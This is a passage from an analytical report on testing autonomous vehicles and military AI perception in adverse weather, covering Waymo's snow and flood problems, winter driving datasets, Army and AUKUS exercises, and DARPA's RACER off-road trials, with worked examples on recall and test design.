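Waymo counts over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which is enough to compare its cars with human drivers in ordinary conditions. KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026) mentions an insurance industry study that found fewer police-reported crashes than among human drivers in a handful of cities. But an average over so many miles could conceal a serious problem in snow. Suppose that snow accounts for 0.1 percent of a fleet's miles and that the crash rate there is ten times as high. The overall rate, as a multiple of the rate in clear weather,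 is

$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 10 = 1.009$$

The snow would raise the average by less than 1 percent, too little for anyone to notice. The made-up share of snow in this example is probably close to the real one. In *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, a Waymo employee named Chen says snowy conditions often make up less than 5 percent of the company's driving data, and rarer conditions a fraction of a percent.

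### What the cars have to recognize

Waymo treats snow as a range of conditions. Snowfall can range from a few flakes to a whiteout, and the road may have ice, slush, a light dusting, or bare tire tracks between strips of snow. The company trains its software to distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. The car then adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking to the surface, and shares its measurements with other cars in the same city.

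Sharing road conditions between cars could be especially useful on black ice, which is nearly invisible even to advanced sensors, according to Frances Zhu, a professor at the Colorado School of Mines. The first car may discover the ice only when its wheels begin to slip, but the next could slow down before reaching it. Waymo has not published how often its software identifies each surface correctly.

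Zhu, quoted in Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?*, also expects trouble on unevenly plowed roads. A human driver can find the lane from a bit of curb or the shape of a snowbank, but software has difficulty with such cues. When snow covers the lane markings, the car has to rely on its stored map and the movement of other vehicles.

Waymo combines road driving with simulation and closed courses, where engineers can make a car lose traction on ice, and has also used a snow chamber. The simulated scenes include Bourbon Street in New Orleans under snow, after a storm there that Waymo describes as a once-in-100-years event. That simulation is probably informative about how the car reacts to a slippery street, but less certain to show whether its cameras would cope with real snow there, for the same reasons that simulated infrared scenes were hard to validate.

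### Denver's missing winter

Waymo began driving in Denver in September 2025, partly to prepare for cold weather, but the city then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century. About a dozen cars spent five months mapping the streets and encountered very little snow. Natural-environment tests usually have this problem because testers can't control the weather, and Waymo's ability to move cars to other cities only partly solved it.

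Spokesperson Sandy Karp argued that the lack of snow did not matter much, because lessons from any one vehicle, including those from routine snowstorms in Minneapolis, benefit the whole fleet. If so, Minneapolis can serve as an environmental analog for Denver. This is very plausible for some parts of the problem, since a snowflake reflects a laser pulse in much the same way in both cities, but less plausible for plowing, parking and the places where snow piles up. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Waymo itself was still learning "how each city responds to snow." The company was also adjusting its charging schedules for freezing temperatures and working out where to drop passengers when a snowbank is in the way.

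The company could test the claim fairly cheaply. Engineers would train a version of the software without any snowy data from Denver, then compare its errors on recordings from the few snowy days there with its errors on snowy days in Minneapolis that they had also kept out of training. Similar error rates would support Karp's argument.

Denver gets much more snow than Waymo's earlier markets. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* puts the city's annual snowfall at about 56 inches, although the 30-year normal at its airport is 47. Nashville, the coldest city Waymo served before Denver, gets less than five inches.

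### Opening a city in stages

Waymo removes human safeguards one at a time. In Denver, some cars first had a specialist in the driver's seat, and others later carried only passengers or nobody. *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) reports that by late August 2026, dozens of cars had been carrying employees for more than a month. Public rides began on September 1 across 60 square miles, according to *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026). The Denver cars use lidar, radar and 13 cameras, and have equipment to clean off snow.

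Waymo is following the same sequence in Detroit. Its cars there began driving without a specialist in October 2026, almost a year after testing started, and only employees will be able to ride at first. The Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026) quotes an analyst who expects the service to open to the public in early 2027.

These stages depend on who is in the car, so a service can pass through all of them in good weather. The employee rides that Chuang describes took place in summer. A more cautious release would repeat the whole sequence for rain, light snow and packed snow. Waymo may do something like this internally, since it promises clear guidelines on when its cars will operate in local conditions. It has not said how much snow would stop them, and it did not answer when TNW asked whether the Denver cars would drive in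 snow. Scott Moura, a professor at Berkeley, was also noncommittal when KUNC asked about safety in bad weather in Denver.

Regulators impose stages of their own. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. After it approved a larger domain for Waymo in November 2025, Waymo had to ask the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The department can also withdraw part of a permission, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction zone. The company then stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. A regulator could use the same power after a series of failures in snow,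 although weather played no part in this decision.

### Pausing for storms

Rain caused Waymo more visible trouble in 2026 than snow did. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in May because its cars had difficulty avoiding flooded streets. The company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta after a software update meant to fix the fault.

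The San Antonio service resumed in September with further updates, including one for detecting floodwater, and opened to all riders on October 14, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Five weeks later, a storm dropped 2.31 inches of rain on downtown San Francisco in one day, almost as much as the city normally gets in November. Waymo had monitored the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance, but at least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets, and the company suspended service shortly after 11 a.m. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) describes one car that stood in a flooded intersection for half an hour before remote operators moved it to the right-hand lane.

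Some of these cars may have correctly detected the water and stopped. That would be better than driving into it, but a car that stops in an intersection blocks traffic and leaves its passenger surrounded by water. It would be more useful for a taxi to recognize a flood early enough to take another street, though the easiest solution is to keep the taxis off the road. The robot vehicles of the PerceptOR program also had trouble with water.

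Waymo paused its Bay Area service the following week, at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the expected storms arrived, and planned to bring it back gradually as the weather improved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Pausing that early loses fares when the forecast is wrong, but waiting until the streets flood strands passengers. A company that records its forecasts, pauses and stuck cars can work out over several winters how severe a forecast should be before it stops service.

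### Public data sets for bad weather

Waymo does not share most of its winter recordings, so university researchers have made their own. According to Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues in *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), the first driving data set devoted to adverse conditions came from Canada. *3D ToF LiDAR in Mobile Robotics* (2022) reviews several others, including Seeing Through Fog and the Winter Adverse Driving dataSet (WADS), both listed in the table below.

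| Data set | Where and when | Sensors and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions | Region of Waterloo, in a variety of winter weather | Eight cameras, a lidar and satellite positioning, with 7,000 labeled frames |
| Seeing Through Fog | More than 10,000 km in northern Europe, in different kinds and degrees of bad weather | 100,000 labels for object detection |
| WADS | Michigan's snow belt | Lidar, with each point assigned to one of 22 classes, including false returns caused by winter weather |
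| Boreas | One route, driven repeatedly for a year, with rain and falling snow | One camera, a 128-channel lidar and an all-round radar, with the car's position known to the centimeter |

Developers can use the Canadian set to train a detector on winter scenes, but not to measure how much performance the detector loses in winter, because the set has no summer images. They could test the detector on summer images from another collection, but the streets, cameras and traffic would differ too. The Army had the same difficulty separating the effects of the desert from those of the July heat in its Comanche images.

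*Boreas* (Burnett, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) largely solves that problem. It contains more than 350 kilometers of driving along one repeated route, so a researcher can compare the same street corner in July and in January. Seeing Through Fog covers far more ground, which makes it better for testing whether a detector works in new places.

Weather records can also be more detailed than a label such as "rain". SMART-Rain, another dataset in the review, contains recordings at several levels of rainfall and uses lidar data from clear weather as the reference. With such data, a developer can plot errors against rainfall and look for the level at which performance drops sharply. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) lists datasets that cover other difficult conditions, such as direct sunlight, night, and ice on the windshield.

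A repeated route supports two experiments, one on the loss in bad weather and the other on how much extra training recovers. A researcher would:

1. train a detector on some of the clear days;
2. test it on other clear days and on snowy ones, to measure the loss;
3. train a second version with some of the snowy days added, keeping the total number of images the same;
4. test both versions on snowy days that neither has been trained on, to measure the recovery.

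The third step matters because more images of any kind may improve a detector. In the simulated lane-finding study described earlier, training on snow scenes recovered nearly all of the performance that the camera-based post detectors had lost. Simulated snow is more uniform than real snow, however, so a detector on a real street might recover less.

Even a good result from a repeated route shows only how snow affects detection in a familiar place, because the detector was trained on the same buildings and trees in clear weather. This suits a taxi that will drive the same streets for years, but an army vehicle may first encounter snow in a country where its detector was never trained.

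### What an army could borrow

Repeating the same route is probably the easiest civilian practice for military test centers to copy. Yuma and Fort Greely already have surveyed courses, and a crew could drive one of them every two weeks for a year, using the same cameras and passing the same parked vehicles. That would give 26 recordings of each scene, including the thaw and the first snow, which fall outside the main winter test season in Alaska. An instrumented vehicle could log visibility, road surface and snow depth during each drive.

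Staged release would also work for an army, especially with stages for weather. A commander might allow a robot supply truck to drive alone on dry roads, require a safety driver in rain, and forbid it to drive in fog until testers had more data. Stopping in storms also makes sense on a base at home, where a late delivery does little harm.

An enemy may attack during a storm because sensors and aircraft work badly then, and a unit that needs supplies can't always wait for better weather. Enemies also hide vehicles and damage roads, whereas drivers near a self-driving taxi in Denver generally want it to detect them.

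Armies would find Waymo's maps and mileage even harder to match. Waymo maps a city for months before it carries passengers, and the map is most valuable when snow hides the lane markings. Soldiers who have just arrived in a new country may have satellite images but no centimeter-accurate record of each curb. Ten test vehicles each driving 100 miles a day would need about 740 years to cover 270 million miles. Military developers therefore have to choose their test conditions more carefully, because they can't count on meeting rare ones by chance.

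### Commercial cars on Army ground

The U.S. Army had rented its Fort Greely track to carmakers for more than a decade when it reported that the track could hold 35 vehicles and that nearly every major manufacturer had tested there. The companies pay the full cost. Staff will carry an opaque screen when they have to walk past a competitor's car. Test track manager Dan Coakley said that by late February, the alternative is to go abroad.

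Most of that work tests braking, cornering and traction control in runs of 2,000 feet or less. The track suits these tests because crews can keep its surface in a known state, but a groomed oval has few of the sights that confuse a self-driving car.

In November 2026, Waymo drove on public roads in Fairbanks, Alaska, about 100 miles from Fort Greely, with a specialist at the wheel. RedState's *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (2026), an opinion piece, quotes the governor's announcement of heavy-snow testing and relays comments that Jackson Fox, the city's transportation planning director, emailed to the local station KUAC. Fox listed ice fog, snow berms and pavement markings hidden under ice among the challenges. The Army's risk matrix for cold regions gives little guidance on how ice fog affects cameras, so the Fairbanks results could be valuable to Army testers if Waymo shared them.

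The Army is testing commercial self-driving vehicles on two of its bases. In May 2026, it launched the Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS) challenge with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*, reports up to $30 million in prizes. The long-term aim is to replace some of the more than 150,000 ordinary cars, vans and trucks that the Defense Department uses to move people and supplies.

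Five teams reached the current stage, at Fort Benning in Georgia and Fort Hood in Texas. At Fort Benning, drivers are spending the first few weeks mapping approved routes by hand, which exclude the airfield, ammunition points and tactical compounds. The vehicles will then drive themselves, at first with a safety driver, in tests that run through the end of 2026.

The Army can copy Waymo more closely in ROADS than in a combat program because the routes are mapped, the vehicles won't be under fire, and trips can be canceled in a storm. However, the trials cover a narrow range of weather. They began in November at two bases with mild winters, so they will include cool days and some rain but are unlikely to include much snow, and they will miss the bases' hot summers. The Army would need to test the vehicles through at least one northern winter before using them at Fort Greely.

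## Since 2020: military exercises as places to collect data and test AI

The self-driving vehicles at Fort Benning and Fort Hood follow mapped routes, and nobody tries to hide from them. In field exercises, by contrast, units drive real vehicles across open country and hide them under nets from soldiers playing the enemy. The Army already pays for these exercises to train its troops, so a developer who flies a camera overhead can record hours of realistic movement at little added cost. DARPA took its RACER robot vehicles to the National Training Center, where the Army holds such exercises.

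Training comes first, however, which makes data collection harder. The dates depend on when troops and ranges are free, so an exercise may miss the first snow by a month. A tank company that crosses a valley at dawn won't repeat the crossing at noon so that a developer can compare images in different light. Crews swap vehicles and change plans without telling the data team, which makes the ground truth less reliable. Data rights can also be a problem, because footage may reveal an ally's tactics, and the company that recorded it may not want competitors to train on it. Most of the vehicles are also friendly, and a detector trained on American tanks may do worse on Russian ones, which are lower and have rounder turrets.

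### Project Convergence at Yuma

Project Convergence is a series of Army demonstrations of software that links sensors to weapons. The first took place at Yuma in 2020. C4ISRNET's *Inside the Army’s futuristic test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* describes about six weeks of work in the desert, which ended with live firing on September 23.

In one engagement, satellites photographed the battlefield and sent the images to a ground station in Washington State. A program called Prometheus searched the images for targets, and the station sent the results to Yuma over a satellite link (C4ISRNET, *US Army uses satellites to affect the state of the battlefield*, 2020). Another program, FIRESTORM, recommended a weapon. Operators approved the choice, and a cannon fired at a target 40 kilometers away.

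Army officials claimed that the software had cut the time between collecting sensor data and ordering a weapon to fire from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. That figure does not show whether Prometheus identified targets correctly. One official said its accuracy was still improving, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to check what it had found. Until its accuracy is known, a time that includes the drone's flight is the fairer figure.

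In one perception test, a Gray Eagle drone carried both Dead Center and a system from Project Maven, a Pentagon program started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The two systems had overlapping functions, and an Army officer said that putting both on the same aircraft helped show how they compared.

This is a good design because the comparison needs less data when both systems encounter roughly the same targets, light and dust. In the earlier example of two detectors that miss 20 and 24 percent of vehicles, a team needed about 850 separate views for each. If both detectors instead processed the same views, and 16 percent of the vehicles were missed by both, about 300 views would be enough, because only the vehicles that one detector finds and the other misses affect the comparison. C4ISRNET does not report which system did better on the Gray Eagle.

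Brigadier General Ross Coffman told reporters that the Army had used machine learning during the six weeks to train algorithms to identify various types of enemy forces. C4ISRNET doesn't explain how engineers installed the new versions, or whether they kept any recordings out of training. If they trained on all the recordings, the September demonstration is weak evidence that the software could find other vehicles.

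### Scarlet Dragon and the snow

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army rapid-deployment force based at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, uses its Scarlet Dragon exercises to develop the Maven Smart System. This software highlights possible targets in images and passes them to the people who decide whether to fire.

The first exercise, in late 2020, was easy. Soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The target was an odd choice because armies use inflatable tanks as decoys. A detector that identifies one as a tank passes this test, but in a war the same result could lead an army to waste a missile on a decoy.

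Later exercises were more ambitious. For the fourth, in October 2021, the Army planned to have F-35s drop two live bombs on range targets that an AI tool had selected, according to Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021). Defence Connect's *US military tests Scarlet Dragon AI platform* describes a search of 7,200 square kilometers of satellite images for simulated targets, some the size of a "10-square-foot box." That phrase could mean an area of 10 square feet, which covers about ten pixels in an image with 30-centimeter pixels, or a box 10 feet on each side, which covers about a hundred.

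False alarms matter a lot in such a large area. Suppose a detector finds all 20 targets but raises one false alarm for every 10 square kilometers. Analysts then have 740 detections to check, and precision is 2.7 percent.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle of development and testing, timed to match the exercises. Soldiers recalled noticing that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they consulted the developers, who quickly improved it for a range of conditions. At a test center, the developers might not have learned of the same fault until they read a report months later.

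A 90-day cycle also means a new version may arrive each season. Running the autumn version on the winter images as well would help separate the weather's effect from the update's.

Snow became an urgent problem in February 2022, when the corps sent people to Europe to join a targeting cell that supported Ukraine. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the AI was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks at first. The team gathered more satellite images, pressed Microsoft, Amazon and others for better algorithms, and had the algorithms retrained overnight on images of the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then started to find vehicles.

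By then the corps had held at least four Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which it had apparently practiced passing targets from analysts to guns much more than it had tested whether the software could recognize a tank in snow.

Manson doesn't separate the effect of the snow from those of a new country and a new kind of target, and neither she nor Probasco gives an error rate for bad weather. The Army could measure the effect of snow fairly cheaply with January and May satellite images of a tank park in a northern U.S. state, where the same tanks would be standing in much the same places. Some of the difference would come from the lower winter sun, which the Army could account for using images from a January day without snow.

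Fort Bragg is a poor place to collect data or test AI in snow, because North Carolina's cold days seldom bring snow that lasts. The US Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* describes a later exercise there on a cold December day, in which drones and counter-drone systems shared data through Maven.

### Retraining a model during a flight

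In April 2023, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which cooperate on military technology under the AUKUS pact, tried to retrain models during a trial instead of overnight. At Upavon, in southwest England, they used a mixed swarm of air and ground robots to detect and track military targets. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that over 70 military and civilian staff and contractors took part. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) claims several world firsts, including retraining models in flight and exchanging them between the countries' drones.

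The Australian account describes this as retraining "at the edge," which means on or near the vehicle rather than in a distant data center. Typically, a drone sends back images of something the model doesn't recognize, and a person labels them. A computer then trains the existing model further on a mixture of these images and older ones. After a quick check, the computer sends the new parameters to the drone, which loads them without landing. The older images are needed because a model trained only on the new ones can stop recognizing vehicles it learned earlier, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

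According to Forces News, the vehicles at Upavon included Challenger 2 tanks, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and an OT-90, an armored carrier from the former Eastern Bloc. Hiring old equipment is a sensible way around the shortage of enemy vehicles. But testing a retrained model on the same OT-90 at the same airfield would repeat the weakness of MSTAR, which has only one BTR-70.

A better test would use a second OT-90 at another site and include the older targets. If the new version found the OT-90 but missed more Challengers than before, a commander might prefer the old version. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* calls the setting a "representative environment." An English airfield in April may well represent northern Europe in spring, but it can't represent many other places where the three countries might fight.

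The three countries worked together again at a Project Convergence exercise in February and March 2024, where an AUKUS team retrained AI and installed it on several countries' drones. Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials* quotes a British government laboratory calling this the first use of autonomy and AI sensing "in a real-time military environment." This claim is hard to reconcile with the Gray Eagle flights at Yuma in 2020, unless the laboratory meant the first use by AUKUS.

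According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), the partners ran AI algorithms in sequence to support target detection and decisions. Errors can build up in such a sequence. If three algorithms each handle 90 percent of targets correctly, and their errors are independent, all three will handle about 73 percent of targets correctly.

Britain has also held trials designed to collect data. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land sea and air* describes a five-day trial at Portland Harbour in which around 200 people recorded visible, infrared and radar data from ships, ground vehicles and aircraft in mission-based scenarios. Organizers of such a trial can choose scenarios that suit the sensors, which avoids many of the problems of a training exercise. But collecting data this way takes more dedicated labor, in this case up to about 1,000 working days.

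### Yuma, Fort Hood and the Canadian Arctic

In September 2026, Yuma hosted Falcon Peak 26.2, a month-long experiment in defending against small drones. *Operation Falcon Peak 26.2 concludes testing at YPG* (Emery, 2026) reports 378 detections, 75 turn-backs, 12 engagements and one drone captured on the border. These figures omit missed drones and false alarms, so readers cannot calculate recall or precision from them. One drone might also account for several detections.

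The mention of the border suggests that at least some of the drones were flown by people outside the exercise, in which case nobody knows how many went undetected. Testers can estimate recall by flying their own drones at times the defenders don't know. If the defenders detect 45 out of 50, recall is about 90 percent for that type of drone in that weather. Recall may be lower for a smuggler's drone flying close to the ground.

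At Fort Hood in April 2026, cavalry soldiers tried a self-driving model from the company Scout AI during a field exercise. *The First Team tests autonomous vehicles* (Winston, 2026) describes the goal as improving the system with soldiers' feedback, but gives no results. Soldiers may well notice faults that an engineer would overlook, such as a vehicle stopping on a ridge where the enemy can spot it. To learn about perception, the team would also need to log the time, place and cause of every intervention (when a human takes over from the vehicle). The cause matters because interventions due to tall grass call for a different fix than those due to dust.

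Arctic expeditions could provide scenes that neither base has. In early 2025, American, Canadian and Finnish soldiers took part in Operation Nanook-Nunalivut, which covered nearly 500 miles of tundra and sea ice in Canada's Northwest Territories. *U.S. Army Arctic Regions Test Center personnel support major joint expedition* (Schauer, 2025) reports that the Alaskan test center sent two staff members and two all-terrain vehicles it had already tested, but mentions no test of perception software. A camera, a lidar and a satellite receiver on each vehicle could have recorded a great deal of data on snow and ice if someone had kept the lenses clear.

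### Data from real wars

Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who led Project Maven's daily work, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in real wars, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026). He argued that this was the only way to improve them and to develop soldiers' trust and skill in using them.

An early deployment in Somalia gives him some support. Manson explains in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), that the software assessed each video frame separately, so detections flickered on and off. This distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using the software. At 30 frames a second, a detector that finds a person in 80 percent of frames misses that person in about six frames every second. A developer who looked only at the 80 percent figure might not realize how irritating this would be. The Maven team sent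 someone who understood the analysts' work to help adjust the system, and it eventually detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted.

Cukor's claim that war is the only way to improve the software seems too strong. Analysts watching drone video in an exercise would also have complained about the flicker, and nobody's life would have depended on the result. But war does supply enemy vehicles and an enemy who is really trying to survive.

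The war in Ukraine is a particularly rich source of data because it has lasted through several full years of snow, spring mud, summer crops and bare autumn trees, on farmland and in woods and towns. Most of the real tank pictures in the synthetic-image study described earlier seem to come from it. But Ukraine has no hot desert, tropical forest or polar night. Drones also record much of the footage and fly less in thick fog, high wind and icing, so the worst weather is probably underrepresented.

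Wartime labels have a less obvious bias, because analysts can label only the vehicles they find. Suppose 100 vehicles are in the open and 100 are hidden, and analysts find 90 of the first group and 20 of the second. A detector that finds 95 percent of the open vehicles and 40 percent of the hidden ones would then score

$$\frac{0.95 \times 90 + 0.40 \times 20}{110} = 85\%$$

on the labeled images, while its recall on all 200 vehicles is only 67.5 percent. The real gap could be larger, since the 20 hidden vehicles that analysts found were probably the worst hidden. The tanks heading for Kyiv in 2022 are an extreme case, because a long line of vehicles on a road is about as easy to find as tanks ever are.

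Militaries can also record an adversary's equipment in peacetime. The Maven team collected a large set of images of Chinese vessels, and its algorithms sometimes recognized a Chinese destroyer. Manson told Hendrix that spray on the lens of a small drone boat could make the software lose track of a ship. Developers need images of Chinese ships to train a model to recognize them, but they could study the effect of spray using friendly ships in rough seas.

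### How to turn an exercise into a test

In an exercise, unlike a battle, somebody can record where every vehicle was, including those that nobody found. A test office that is independent of the developers could use this advantage as follows:

1. **Freeze the model.** The office stores a copy before the first day. Soldiers can still use newer versions during the exercise, because the office can run the frozen copy on the same recordings afterward.
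2. **Put a position recorder on every vehicle, on both sides.** The office keeps the positions sealed until the exercise ends. Observers note when crews put up nets or start engines.
3. **Log the weather every minute,** near the targets as well as the sensor. The log includes visibility, and someone notes the snow cover and mud each morning and evening.
4. **Hold back some days.** After the exercise, the office sorts the days by weather, draws some at random from each group and gives the developers the rest for retraining. A draw made in advance could put every foggy day in the developers' share. If there was only one foggy day, the office should keep it for testing.
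5. **Count passes, not frames.** A pass is one continuous period in which a vehicle is in the sensor's line of sight. A vehicle behind a hill doesn't count, but one under a net does. The office decides beforehand what counts as finding it, such as a steady detection for two seconds.
6. **Score each condition separately,** and report false alarms per hour alongside recall.

The held-back days from a two-week exercise might give these invented results for the frozen model:

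| Weather | Passes | Vehicles found | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 120 | 108 | 90% | 83 to 94% |
| Rain | 40 | 30 | 75% | 60 to 86% |
| Fog | 12 | 6 | 50% | 25 to 75% |
| Snow | 0 | – | Not tested | – |

The model does well in clear weather, but its recall in fog could be anywhere from poor to fairly good. Even that range is too narrow if all 12 passes come from one morning, because they share the same fog.

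Suppose the developers then retrain the model on data from the days they received, and the new version finds the same six vehicles in fog plus three more. If the two versions were equally good, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three differences favored the new one. The office would need more test data from fog before it could recommend the new version for those conditions.

The table should keep its empty snow row so that a commander doesn't assume the overall recall of 84 percent also applies in snow.

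## 2021 to 2026: DARPA's RACER trials and fast retraining

A self-driving off-road vehicle may encounter terrain unlike anything in its training data, as the Army's targeting software did with snow in Ukraine. DARPA began studying this problem in 2021 through its Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) program. When the program ended, DARPA claimed that engineers could now retrain a vehicle for new terrain in a day.

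DARPA (2020) planned RACER as a four-year effort to ensure that software no longer limited robot vehicles. DARPA's call for simulation proposals, *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), puts the limit of earlier military systems at an average of 2.5 meters a second (5.6 miles an hour) in complex terrain. The new vehicles were to keep up with an M1 Abrams tank. In AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*, program manager Stuart Young estimated the tank's average speed at about 28 kilometers an hour (17 miles an hour).

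### Vehicles, teams and data

In October 2021, DARPA chose three teams, led by Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). It gave them identical vehicles, as it had in LAGR. Each was a modified Polaris all-terrain vehicle, 11 feet long and weighing 2 tons, with lidar, radar, and stereo, color and infrared cameras.

In the second phase, DARPA added a 12-ton tracked vehicle, 20 feet long. The teams led by JPL and the University of Washington continued, with the Washington team joined by Overland AI, a company that grew out of the university's research. Using two different vehicles complicates perception because a sapling that stops the Polaris may snap under the tracked vehicle. The vehicles can share a map of heights, but each needs its own map of passable ground.

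According to DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022), the agency gave the teams over 100 terabytes of sensor data from more than 500 kilometers of terrain in the Mid-Atlantic and on the West Coast. The sensors produced four terabytes an hour, so the collection represents only about 25 hours of driving, probably in few kinds of weather.

The teams also recorded their own data. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Rochester Push Limits of Off-Road Autonomy* mentions rough ground in western Pennsylvania and an all-terrain-vehicle park in Ohio. The university worked with an off-road racing team to train its software. Racing drivers can show how to drive fast on rough ground, but they have no reason to avoid hill crests, where an enemy could easily spot the vehicle. Young told AFCEA that RACER would address such tactics in the second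 phase.

DARPA also paid for better off-road simulators, with a first-phase budget of about $6 million. Like the simulators described earlier, these had to reproduce how grass looks to a camera, but they also had to reproduce what happens when a vehicle weighing several tons drives through it. DARPA still considered field trials the main way to confirm that a system worked.

### Eight experiments

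DARPA held its own field experiments about every six months, on courses for which the teams had no data. The table's figures come from three DARPA articles: *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022) for the first two experiments, *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) for the third, and *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) for the fourth. A dash means DARPA's and JPL's articles on the program give no figure.

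| Experiment | Date | Place and terrain | Runs and distance | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March and April 2022 | Fort Irwin, California: desert with rocks, bushes and ditches | More than 40 runs of about 2 miles | Just under 20 mph |
| 2 | September 2022 | Camp Roberts, California: larger and steeper hills | – | – |
| 3 | March 2023 | Fort Irwin | More than 55 runs, 246 miles | About 25 mph |
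| 4 | Fall 2023 | Texas: trees, bushes, rocks, hidden ditches and creeks | More than 30 runs, over 150 miles | 30 mph |
| 5 | By July 2024 | Fort Hood, Texas, then called Fort Cavazos | – | – |
| 6 and 7 | – | – | – | – |
| 8 | By January 2026 | Fort Irwin | – | – |

JPL (2024) claims that its team set new speed and distance records for the project in the fifth experiment, but gives no numbers.

Top speeds rose steadily, but a vehicle may reach its top speed on one easy stretch, so average speed is a better measure. The third experiment covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 miles an hour (4.5 meters a second). This was nearly twice the earlier limit and almost seven times the typical speed of the best PerceptOR system in the desert, but still well below Young's estimate for the tank. The second phase was meant to double the first phase's speed targets.

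None of these articles reports how often a human intervened, so nobody outside the program can tell whether the vehicles needed help once a mile or once every 50 miles. The third experiment was the first in which some vehicles carried no one, while a safety operator followed in another vehicle.

All six *RACER* experiments with a known location took place in California or Texas, although DARPA's program page describes experiments "across the country on a variety of terrain". The first four were in spring or fall. DARPA's descriptions mention no snow, jungle or deep mud. The fourth experiment had the wettest conditions described, with creek crossings and dense, wet vegetation around a creek bed. A good result in these places is fairly strong evidence that a system will work on dry and mixed terrain in the southern United States, but weak evidence that it will work during an Alaskan thaw or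 in a forest in Suriname.

### Texas without a rehearsal

The fourth experiment was the program's clearest test on unfamiliar terrain. The two teams had trained their software elsewhere and had never driven in the Texas training areas or received sensor data from them. They could not practice there before the official runs. According to AFCEA, they knew the location in advance, so a team could have looked for similar terrain closer to home.

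The vehicles drove more than 150 miles with nobody aboard, within a 15-square-mile area. DARPA reports equivalent results at night. This is plausible because lidar works in the dark, but the claim is hard to assess without the number of night runs.

The experiment shows that vehicles running software trained at other sites could cross a lot of new ground in Texas. DARPA has published no comparable score from a familiar site, so it is unclear how much performance fell on arrival. The rise in top speed from 25 to 30 miles an hour could reflect better software, easier terrain or both.

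DARPA also wanted to learn how quickly the teams could adapt. They could improve their software during the experiment, but only on site and in the time available. To measure the improvement, a team could keep an unchanged copy of the software it arrived with and alternate it with the updated version on a course new to both.

### Mapping ground at 25 miles an hour

A faster vehicle has to detect hazards from farther away. If the software takes a time $t$ to respond and the brakes slow the vehicle at a rate $a$, a vehicle moving at speed $v$ needs a stopping distance of

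$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A vehicle that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 meters per second squared needs about 2 meters to stop from 2.5 meters a second and about 21 meters from 25 miles an hour. At roughly 21 meters, the half-meter ditch in the earlier PerceptOR example was smaller than one camera pixel.

The half-second delay is realistic, since *RoadRunner M&M*, a 2024 paper on a mapping network for one of the RACER vehicles, reports the same figure for X-Racer, JPL's earlier driving software. According to the paper, X-Racer classifies what is in the camera images and transfers the results to the lidar points. It combines points from successive moments into a three-dimensional grid around the vehicle, then uses hand-tuned rules to turn the grid into overhead maps. One map gives the height of the ground and another its risk, from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe).

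X-Racer works well near the vehicle, where there are plenty of lidar points. Farther away the points are sparse, and X-Racer fills the gaps by simple interpolation or extrapolation. If there are points on both sides of a ditch but none inside, interpolation will map the ditch as level ground.

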